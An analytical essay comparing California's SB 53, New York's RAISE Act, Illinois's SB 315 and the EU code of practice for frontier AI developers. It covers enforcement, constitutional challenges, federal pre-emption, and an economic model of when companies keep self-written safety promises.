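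Developers would have needed yearly independent audits from 2026 and the ability to shut down their models completely. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations.

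Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

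Newsom then asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent third-party assessments. Wiener's new bill dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener summed up the change on social media as "No liability". Developers can still be liable for harm under other laws, which SB 53 does not change.

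The July 2025 draft kept a version of the audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The committee argued that companies should not assess themselves without independent oversight, just as students should not grade their own exams. Each year, an auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and listed any passages too unclear for compliance to be judged. The attorney general would have received a summary of both findings.

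Before the final vote, lawmakers removed the audits and a requirement to publish internal-use risk assessments. The committee said the amendments were meant to address the opposition's concerns. Removing these provisions probably weakened enforcement more than lowering the maximum penalty did, because the attorney general can't seek any penalty without first learning of a violation.

The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

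### The arguments over the final bill

Supporters argued that the bill would make existing good practice compulsory. The legislature found that under the voluntary system, not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, supported the bill and told the committee that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

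SB 53 addresses only part of Anthropic's worry. A developer under competitive pressure can no longer lawfully ignore its framework, but it can rewrite the framework and publish the change. The act makes it hard for a company to weaken its framework quietly, and its effect depends on whether customers, employees or legislators react to the published change.

The leaders of the expert group welcomed the law for moving toward their principle of "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). But because the audits were dropped, most of the verification falls to whistleblowers and to outsiders who read what developers publish. Newsom described the law as a way to give Californians greater confidence that companies develop these models responsibly, and he called for aligning it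 with any federal standards that were at least as protective (*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025).

Meta and OpenAI were among the most vocal opponents, according to GovTech, and OpenAI warned Newsom that the bill would create duplicative and burdensome requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the amendments made OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation look even weaker. Another trade association, the Chamber of Progress, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said developers would have to plan for speculative misuse. The final text gives developers so much freedom over what their plans contain that they largely decide how much planning to do.

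The business groups had a better argument about coverage. Small companies can build powerful models, they pointed out, and the governor's own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom had made much the same criticism of SB 1047. The final act nevertheless kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test, and Newsom did not repeat his objection in his signing message. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left those risks to later legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

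### CalOPPA and SB 53 compared

SB 53 is stricter than CalOPPA about companies departing from their published policies or changing them, and its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times as high. Both laws list topics that a policy must cover but set no minimum level of protection.

| | CalOPPA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Operators of commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from Californians, whatever their size | Frontier developers; only those with revenue above $500 million need a framework |
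| Content | Five topics, plus disclosures about online tracking added in 2013 | Ten topics |
| Mental state for a departure | Knowing and willful, or negligent and material | None stated |
| Notice period | 30 days after notice to post a missing policy; none for breaking a posted one | None |
| Amendment | Policy must describe how the operator announces material changes | Developer must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days of making it |
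| Enforcer | Attorney general, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers; private plaintiffs only if they lost money or property | Attorney general only |
| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the UCL | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

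## New York's RAISE Act, the EU code and challenges to state law

New York took the central sentence of its law almost word for word from SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The act uses California's list of ten topics and the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

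The two laws differ in how much a framework has to explain. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the two wordings as equivalent, but California's legislators had deleted a phrase similar to "in detail" from their own bill. A framework that promises to test models "when appropriate" probably satisfies SB 53. New York's attorney general could argue that the same framework isn't detailed enough to comply, and failing to publish a compliant document is itself a ground for a penalty. Requiring detail doesn't make a framework any more protective, however, because a developer could describe in detail a plan to do very little.

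The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. As in California, a developer that departs from its framework violates the act whatever its state of mind, and private citizens can't sue. Like California's law, the act doesn't say what counts as a single violation. If a developer skipped ten promised tests and a court counted each one separately, the maximum penalty would be $28 million in New York and $10 million in California. If the court counted them as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in both states.

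New York's officials will also receive more information, and sooner. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule the state must agree to. The office receiving them may pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 has no such provision for these summaries.

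The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. But New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects people who report a violation of law, including former employees and individual contractors. A freelance tester who reports a skipped test may therefore be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

### The version that never took effect

The legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. According to the news site PYMNTS, it prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could therefore have broken the law while following its own protocol. Developers also had to submit redacted copies of their protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison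 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It did not yet use a revenue test.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole article before any of it had taken effect. It addressed her objection mostly by leaving the specifics to each developer. It also dropped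 the ban on unreasonably risky models, as California had done between SB 1047 and SB 53.

### Whether New York's new office can set minimum content

The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not safety. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

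Large developers must also pay the costs of administering the act. The office should therefore avoid the funding problem that California's Department of Justice foresaw, although the act doesn't clearly allow the attorney general to spend the money on lawsuits.

The office must review the incident reports that developers send it. The act doesn't require the office to receive or read their frameworks, but the office could change that by regulation. Section 1429 authorizes it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks.

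The office might be able to use this power to set minimum content, for instance by requiring every developer to test whether its models can help with biological weapons before releasing them. The law firm Alston & Bird, writing before Hochul signed the amendment, read the power broadly and described the department as responsible for "setting standards for frontier AI model safety, transparency, and incident reporting". Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

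The text gives the broad reading little support. Every example in section 1429 concerns information, and the legislature had just repealed a rule about which models developers could release. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making policy that the legislature declined to make. A developer challenging a mandatory kill switch would first cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of their own.

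The office would have a stronger legal basis for a rule about how specific a framework must be. The act already requires detail, and the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings. The office could plausibly require each developer to name the tests it runs, the result that would count as crossing a threshold, and what it would then do. Developers would still choose the level of protection, but they would find it much harder to rely on vague promises. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

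### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

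The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate sent to the house, contains the same comply-with clause as the other two laws and the same maximum penalties as New York's. It also sets out how the audits are meant to work. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

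The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that departs from its framework.

Under the Illinois design, unlike SB 53 as passed, an auditor with access to the company's records checks for skipped tests every year. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a weak framework should pass if the developer follows it.

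### The EU code of practice

In the European Union, a regulator reads the company's framework. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this in more detail than the act does. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

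Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety and security framework and commits to implementing it. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it must justify its choices. It sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, part of the Commission, within five business days of finalizing it. At least once a year, the company must send the office an assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must list any departures and the reasons for them. Before releasing a model, the company submits a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

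If the AI Office finds a threshold implausibly high, it can ask the company to explain. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is weaker than the American statutes in one respect. A signatory that departs from its framework breaks a voluntary commitment, and to impose a fine the Commission must generally show that the company intentionally or negligently breached the AI Act itself. In New York, departing from the framework violates the statute. But a European provider can't avoid the duty to mitigate systemic risk by writing a framework that promises nothing, because that duty comes from the AI Act and applies whether or not the company signed the code.

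### What was enforceable in December 2026

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who must check the framework or compliance with it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No one, unless the new office makes a rule | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 | Outside auditor, yearly | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
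| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

California was therefore the only state that could penalize a developer for departing from its own framework, but New York was preparing to do the same. New York's new office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James had chosen the unit's leader and was still hiring staff.

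### AB 587 and the ruling in X Corp. v. Bonta

All three state laws make companies publish statements, so the laws can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts generally uphold rules that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled statements. Few rules pass this test, which requires the state to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

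California lost a case of this kind over AB 587, a 2022 law on social media. It required large platforms to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report on them twice a year. The report had to state whether the terms defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and, if so, how. It also had to describe how the platform moderated that content and give figures on the posts the platform had acted against. A platform could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day for failing to report or for misrepresenting its practices. Unlike the UK's Online Safety Act, AB 587 did not require platforms to follow their terms.

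X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued in 2023. The trial judge declined to block the law, finding that the reports were factual. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reversed that decision for the reports on the listed categories. The court reasoned that a platform explaining what it counts as hate speech is taking a position on a contested political question, not offering to sell anything. It based its analysis on the kind of speech the rule compelled, even though the state called the rule a transparency measure. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the provisions too broad, since California could, for example, have asked platforms whether they moderated certain categories without making them define each one.

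The state settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the contested provisions and to pay about $345,000 toward X's legal costs. The duty to post terms of service remained in force.

### Whether the ruling reaches SB 53

A developer challenging SB 53 would first argue that a framework contains a lot of opinion. The developer must state which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and which safeguards would be enough, and informed people disagree about both. A framework also doesn't offer anything for sale. If the developer changes it, SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification, which is itself an argument. The developer could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided a month before the X case. The court blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, partly because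 the rule required them to give opinions about that risk.

The state's best answer is that both rulings concerned companies' judgments about lawful speech. Platforms decide which posts to carry, and the First Amendment protects many of those decisions. In *NetChoice*, the court stressed that the risk companies had to report was children's exposure to speech the state disfavored. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it tests whether a product could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. That disclosure looks more like a chemical plant's accident plan than a definition of hate speech, and there is no major political dispute over whether to prevent chemical attacks. A developer could reply that a model's answers are also speech, so a safeguard that blocks some of them is a form of content moderation. That argument has some force when applied to a filter on biology questions,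 but very little when applied to the security of model weights.

The state would also have a stronger case under strict scrutiny than it had in *X Corp.*, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, because a court might ask why the state compels companies to publish their views on risk when it could require them to run particular tests. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models was less open to this objection than the milder law that replaced it, because the ban regulated conduct.

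The ruling is more likely to endanger parts of SB 53 than all of it. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts, and the comply-with clause regulates conduct, such as skipping a safety test, rather than speech. The descriptions of thresholds and the published justifications are the most exposed. Losing them would seriously weaken the law, because a developer with no duty to set out its thresholds could publish a framework that promised almost nothing. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there could find them persuasive.

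### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could pre-empt all three laws without a court ruling on speech. It has tried several times to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and by November Republicans were circulating new pre-emption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

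President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled, so the suits didn't decide whether other states' laws are valid.

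In July 2026 the FTC took a different route, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly pre-empt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has opposed each of these moves, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if the FTC's theory works against Colorado's act, it fits SB 53 poorly, because a federal ban on deceiving consumers doesn't conflict with a state law that makes companies do what they said they would.

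A federal statute would be a much more serious threat to state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

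Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower but directly targets laws like SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might exclude laws already enacted, or it might cover any duty that goes beyond the federal ones.

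Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026, and Democrats will control the House from January. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This test would be awkward to apply to a comply-with clause, because the protection SB 53 provides depends on what each developer has written. A court could find it stricter than a federal rule for one company and weaker for another.

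The bill would also leave generally applicable state law in place. If it displaced SB 53, California could still sue a developer under the Unfair Competition Law for misleading people about its framework. But the state would have to prove that the statements were likely to deceive, and the maximum penalty would fall to $2,500 per violation.

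## What incentives predict when companies write the standard

The idea of punishing a company for breaking its own rules is older than CalOPPA. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) because governments could not afford to inspect every workplace, and companies that regulated themselves voluntarily tended to ignore their own inspectors when the advice was expensive. Under his scheme, the government would compel each company to write rules suited to its circumstances. After citizens' groups had a chance to comment, an agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. The company would then police itself with independent inspectors, and breaking the approved rules would be punishable by law.

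Under CalOPPA and SB 53, companies write their own rules and can be punished for breaking them, but no agency has to approve the rules first. California can penalize a developer whose framework omits a required topic, but no official can reject a framework because its thresholds are too high. Braithwaite wanted agencies to keep the rules strict by rejecting any that fell below minimum standards set by the legislature.

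Approving companies' plans need not take many staff. American coal mine operators were already writing their own plans for roof support, ventilation and dust, and federal officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most of them in a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan took up to 30. If ten AI developers each submitted a framework that took 30 person-days to review, two people could review them all in under a year. But the reviewers would need to know enough about frontier models to recognize a weak threshold, and people with that knowledge are harder to hire than mine inspectors.

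### Keeping or breaking a promise

In a simple model, a company first chooses how strict a promise to publish and later decides whether to keep it. Keeping it costs an amount C. If the company breaks it, there is a probability p that the state catches it and wins a penalty F. The company then also suffers other losses L, such as customers who leave or legislators who pass a harsher law. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

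C < p × (F + L)

Suppose a developer has promised an outside test before every release, and the test would delay its next model at a cost of $50 million. If the developer skips the test, there is a 20% chance that the state acts and imposes SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. (Apart from the $1 million, all the figures in this example and the next are invented.) The expected fine is $200,000, far less than the cost of the delay. If L is the developer's other losses when the state acts, the developer keeps its promise only if 0.2 × ($1 million + L) is more than $50 million, which requires L to exceed $249 million.

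That assumes customers learn of the breach only if the state acts. If anyone can see from the developer's transparency report that no outsider tested the model, the developer suffers the other losses whether or not the state acts, and those losses need only exceed $49.8 million. Reputation therefore does much more to protect promises that outsiders can check.

Even if every breach were caught, a $1 million fine would be too small, because it is a fiftieth of the cost of the delay. With a 20% chance of enforcement action, fines alone would have to total $250 million to match that cost. That would take 250 violations at California's maximum, or 84 under New York's higher penalty for repeat violations, so whether fines are large enough depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

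Companies sometimes keep expensive promises that nobody is likely to check. A quality control director at a drug company told Braithwaite that his firm had rejected a batch for being slightly too strong, though federal inspectors would probably never have noticed. The firm wanted to show its employees that specifications mattered. The model can represent such motives as a lower cost of compliance, but it can't predict which companies have them.

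### Why a larger fine can weaken the promise

A company can also respond to a penalty by promising less. Suppose the developer expects to release ten models. An outside test would cause a delay costing $5 million for each of seven models and $50 million for each of the other three, because a rival is about to launch. Testing all ten would cost $185 million. A firm promise to test every model is worth $150 million more to the developer than a vague one, because it reassures customers and legislators. The chance of action is still 20%, and the other losses are $49 million each time the state catches a breach.

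With a $1 million fine, each breach costs the developer $10 million on average. It runs the seven cheap tests for $35 million and skips the three expensive ones at an expected cost of $30 million. The total of $65 million is well below the $150 million the promise is worth, so the developer makes the promise even though it will run only seven of the ten tests.

With a $250 million fine, each breach costs the developer $59.8 million on average, so it would be better off running every test than skipping any. But keeping the promise would cost $185 million, and the promise is worth only $150 million. The developer instead promises to arrange outside tests "when appropriate", which leaves it with no legal reason to run any. If it has no other reason to run them, the larger fine reduces the number of tests from seven to zero.

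No fine between these two would have worked better. The developer would run the expensive tests only if the fine exceeded $201 million, but it would stop making the promise at about $143 million. Better detection causes the same problem. If an auditor caught every breach and the fine stayed at $1 million, each breach would cost $50 million, and the developer would again choose the vague promise.

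If a strict promise were worth $200 million to the developer instead of $150 million, the developer would make the promise under the $250 million fine and run all ten tests. Large penalties therefore improve conduct when customers, employees or governments already reward strict promises enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

Under SB 53, the state can penalize a company for even an accidental departure from its published policy, which is one more reason not to publish exact deadlines. The risk is lower under CalOPPA because a violation depends partly on the company's state of mind.

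The freedom to amend a framework has the opposite effect, because a strict promise is less risky to publish if the company can weaken it later. That freedom is also a real weakness. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The developer in the example could promise to test every model, run the seven cheap tests, and weaken its framework before each expensive one. If customers didn't punish the changes too heavily, it would still run seven tests with a $250 million fine in place.

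A developer may also be able to avoid a safeguard without breaking or amending its promise. Many safeguards apply only once a model crosses a danger threshold, and the developer judges whether it has. The developer can persuade itself that the model is below the threshold, and Gallagher reports that one designer of Anthropic's policy has given an insider's account of the pressure to do so.

### How minimum content changes the result

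If the law itself requires an outside test before every release, the developer can no longer escape by writing a vaguer promise. It can only run the test or break the law. With the same costs as before, the number of tests comes out as follows:

| | $1 million fine | $250 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses its own promise | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Law requires a test before every release | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

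In this example, requiring minimum content adds nothing while the fine is small. But it lets a legislature raise the fine or improve detection without pushing companies to make weaker promises.

Shimshack and Ward (2008) found in *Enforcement and over-compliance* that credible enforcement led plants to go further beyond what pollution law required. A plant that fears a fine has good reason to leave itself a margin for error, and when the law sets the limit, it does this by polluting less. A company that sets its own limit can get the same margin by promising less.

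A minimum can also be too strict. Even with a $250 million fine, the developer would skip any required test that cost more than $59.8 million. Braithwaite cites a formal result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard gets tighter, the companies that comply do better, but more companies risk the penalty. Past some point, tightening the standard makes overall performance worse. That point differs between companies, which Braithwaite saw as an argument for approving rules one company at a time and demanding more from those that could comply cheaply.

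A law can set minimum content without specifying a technique. Braithwaite suggested that a mine safety law could require the agency to approve only rules likely to keep a company below six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, a rate that five of the 20 largest coal producers already achieved. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another method, used in American food safety rules. Meat processors identify the points where contamination could occur and set their own limits for each. They don't need advance approval, but inspectors can review their plans and records, and a processor that ships contaminated meat violates the rules regardless of its plan.

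That last safeguard would be hard to copy for catastrophic risk. Inspectors can find contaminated meat before many people eat it, but a law that found violations only after an AI catastrophe would act too late. A minimum standard for frontier AI would have to cover precautions, such as which tests to run. The strongest arguments for letting companies decide what their policies say are about whether officials can choose those precautions well.

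### The case for letting companies write the standard

Developers know far more about their models than any government does. California's expert group, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan works best when officials can't easily measure the result they want and when companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to fit them all. Both conditions hold for frontier AI.

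Braithwaite saw the advantage of inside knowledge in the drug industry. At one Australian plant, the health department sent a single inspector for one announced day a year, while the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. A manager at another plant slipped weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal power to run such a test.

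But a company can use the same knowledge to pick a promise that will never inconvenience it. Braithwaite acknowledged that companies might be more capable of regulating themselves without being more willing, and that they would draft rules to evade the purpose of the law. He had "no satisfactory answer" to this except that companies also evade ordinary regulations, and that short, specific rules are easier to enforce than complicated general ones. He suggested punishing a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them, whereas SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both.

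The second argument is that fixed rules go out of date. An agency that writes one rule for a whole industry must consider every company's objections, and Braithwaite expected the rule to freeze safety methods at the state of the art on the day the agency finished. A company can change its own rule as soon as it finds a better method. Under SB 53 it can also adopt a worse method just as quickly, because no agency has to approve the change, as one would have under Braithwaite's proposal.

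Dean Ball makes the most developed version of this argument for AI. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he writes that nobody yet knows the best safeguards and that "technologists rather than technocrats" will probably lead in setting standards for them. He thinks standards designed by officials now would be more likely to worsen companies' safety practices than to improve them. Advanced AI may also change which protections are possible and which ones people want. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball said his big concern was that society would lock itself into a "suboptimal dynamic".

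This is a strong argument against writing a detailed technical rule into a statute. If a law had required a particular biology test in 2023, developers might still be running it long after every model could pass. The argument is much weaker against a minimum standard that leaves the method open, such as a duty on developers to name their tests, state what result would stop a release, and let an outsider check. Such a rule could still stop a developer from relying on the vague word "appropriate", though the developer could set a stopping point that no model would ever reach.

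To close that gap, someone must judge whether the stopping point is reasonable. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum safety measures based on the best of what companies already promise. Ball's doubts about officials apply to that proposal too. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Braithwaite had used accounting to argue the reverse, that each company should write its own specific rules for an agency to approve. He thought general standards such as "true and fair" were too vague to enforce, because a company could always find an expert to defend its accounts.

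Ball also uses an accounting analogy, but he applies it to verification. He thinks SB 53's open-ended content is arguably a weakness, but he is more troubled that nobody checks whether developers follow their frameworks. He compares this to a law that required Walmart to publish its income but didn't require an auditor to check it. He thinks legislators were probably right to remove the audit provisions from early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the drafts didn't settle who would do the audits or who would supervise the auditors. He would prefer that expert private bodies verify developers' claims under federal oversight.

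Independent checks would give developers a much stronger reason to keep promises they have already made. In the first example, if a violation were certain to be detected, the other losses needed to keep the developer honest would fall from $249 million to $49 million. But the checks would also give developers another reason to make future promises vague. Ball hopes that the verifying bodies would also help the industry write shared standards, which could eventually supply the missing minimum, but a body that companies hire voluntarily has limited power to make those standards strict.

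The third argument is that publication lets outsiders compare companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with "structured transparency" and building evidence from there. In the model, comparison makes a strict promise more valuable, the one change that leads a company to choose a strict policy on its own. It also gives legislators examples they can use to write a minimum standard later.

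Comparing companies' documents only helps if readers can tell which are strict and which are just long. The Assembly committee warned that the reports developers publish with their models vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. A company that tests thoroughly and reports alarming results may look worse than one that ran no tests. Specialists can correct for this, but ordinary customers probably can't, and few read even the privacy policies that concern their own data.

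### Evidence from pollution-prevention laws

State laws on toxic chemicals provide a partial test of these predictions. Massachusetts passed one of the first in 1989, and by 2006, 14 states had similar laws, according to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006). Massachusetts plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how the chemicals move through the plant and write a plan to use less. A state-authorized planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria for rigor.

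The Massachusetts law sets no reduction targets and doesn't require a plant to follow its plan. The state also treats the plans as confidential, as Coglianese and Lazer point out. A plant that ignores its plan therefore faces no fine and little public criticism. A company that responded only to fines and criticism would carry out only the parts of its plan that paid for themselves.

Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) followed just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants to test whether such laws worked. Only 14 states adopted planning laws in the 1990s, so the study could compare how releases changed at plants with and without the duty to plan. Plants covered by the laws made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of treating it afterward. The abstract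 describes the effect as "measurable" but doesn't give its size.

One weakness of the comparison is that states chose whether to pass these laws, and their reasons for doing so may also have reduced pollution. In Massachusetts, residents blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukemia cases, and industry agreed to the planning law to head off outright bans on chemicals. Plants there had reason to cut releases even without a plan. The figures also come from the plants' own reports. And more source reduction projects don't necessarily mean much less pollution. *The impact of pollution prevention* found little rigorous evidence on how effective such projects were, because most earlier research consisted of case studies.

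Later work points in the same direction. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs and found strong evidence that the programs could affect releases. It also found a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. The state programs varied widely, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a duty to plan. An earlier version of the paper cautioned that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

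Purely voluntary programs have a weaker record. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 33/50, a federal program that invited companies to cut toxic releases without offering any specific incentive, and found that joining it was not associated with the fall in releases. The evidence is more favorable but mixed for environmental management systems, the internal plans and audits that many companies adopt by choice. Most studies that Coglianese and Nash reviewed linked these systems to lower pollution. But British sites with them kept better records and trained more workers without having fewer accidents. Companies that adopt a system may also have already been more committed to cutting pollution.

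The planning laws probably worked by making companies look for savings. Coglianese and Lazer explain that a manager may never look for a cheaper, cleaner process if the search seems likely to cost more than it would save. Once the law requires the search, the company may find changes that benefit it, such as a way for a chemical plant to waste less solvent and therefore buy less.

An AI developer might benefit from planning in the same way, for example by finding a cheap method of protecting its model weights. But delaying a release by two months for a safety test saves it nothing. Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public only if regulators make sure they do. The pollution studies are therefore better evidence for the duty to write a framework than for the comply-with clause, which matters most when keeping a promise is expensive.

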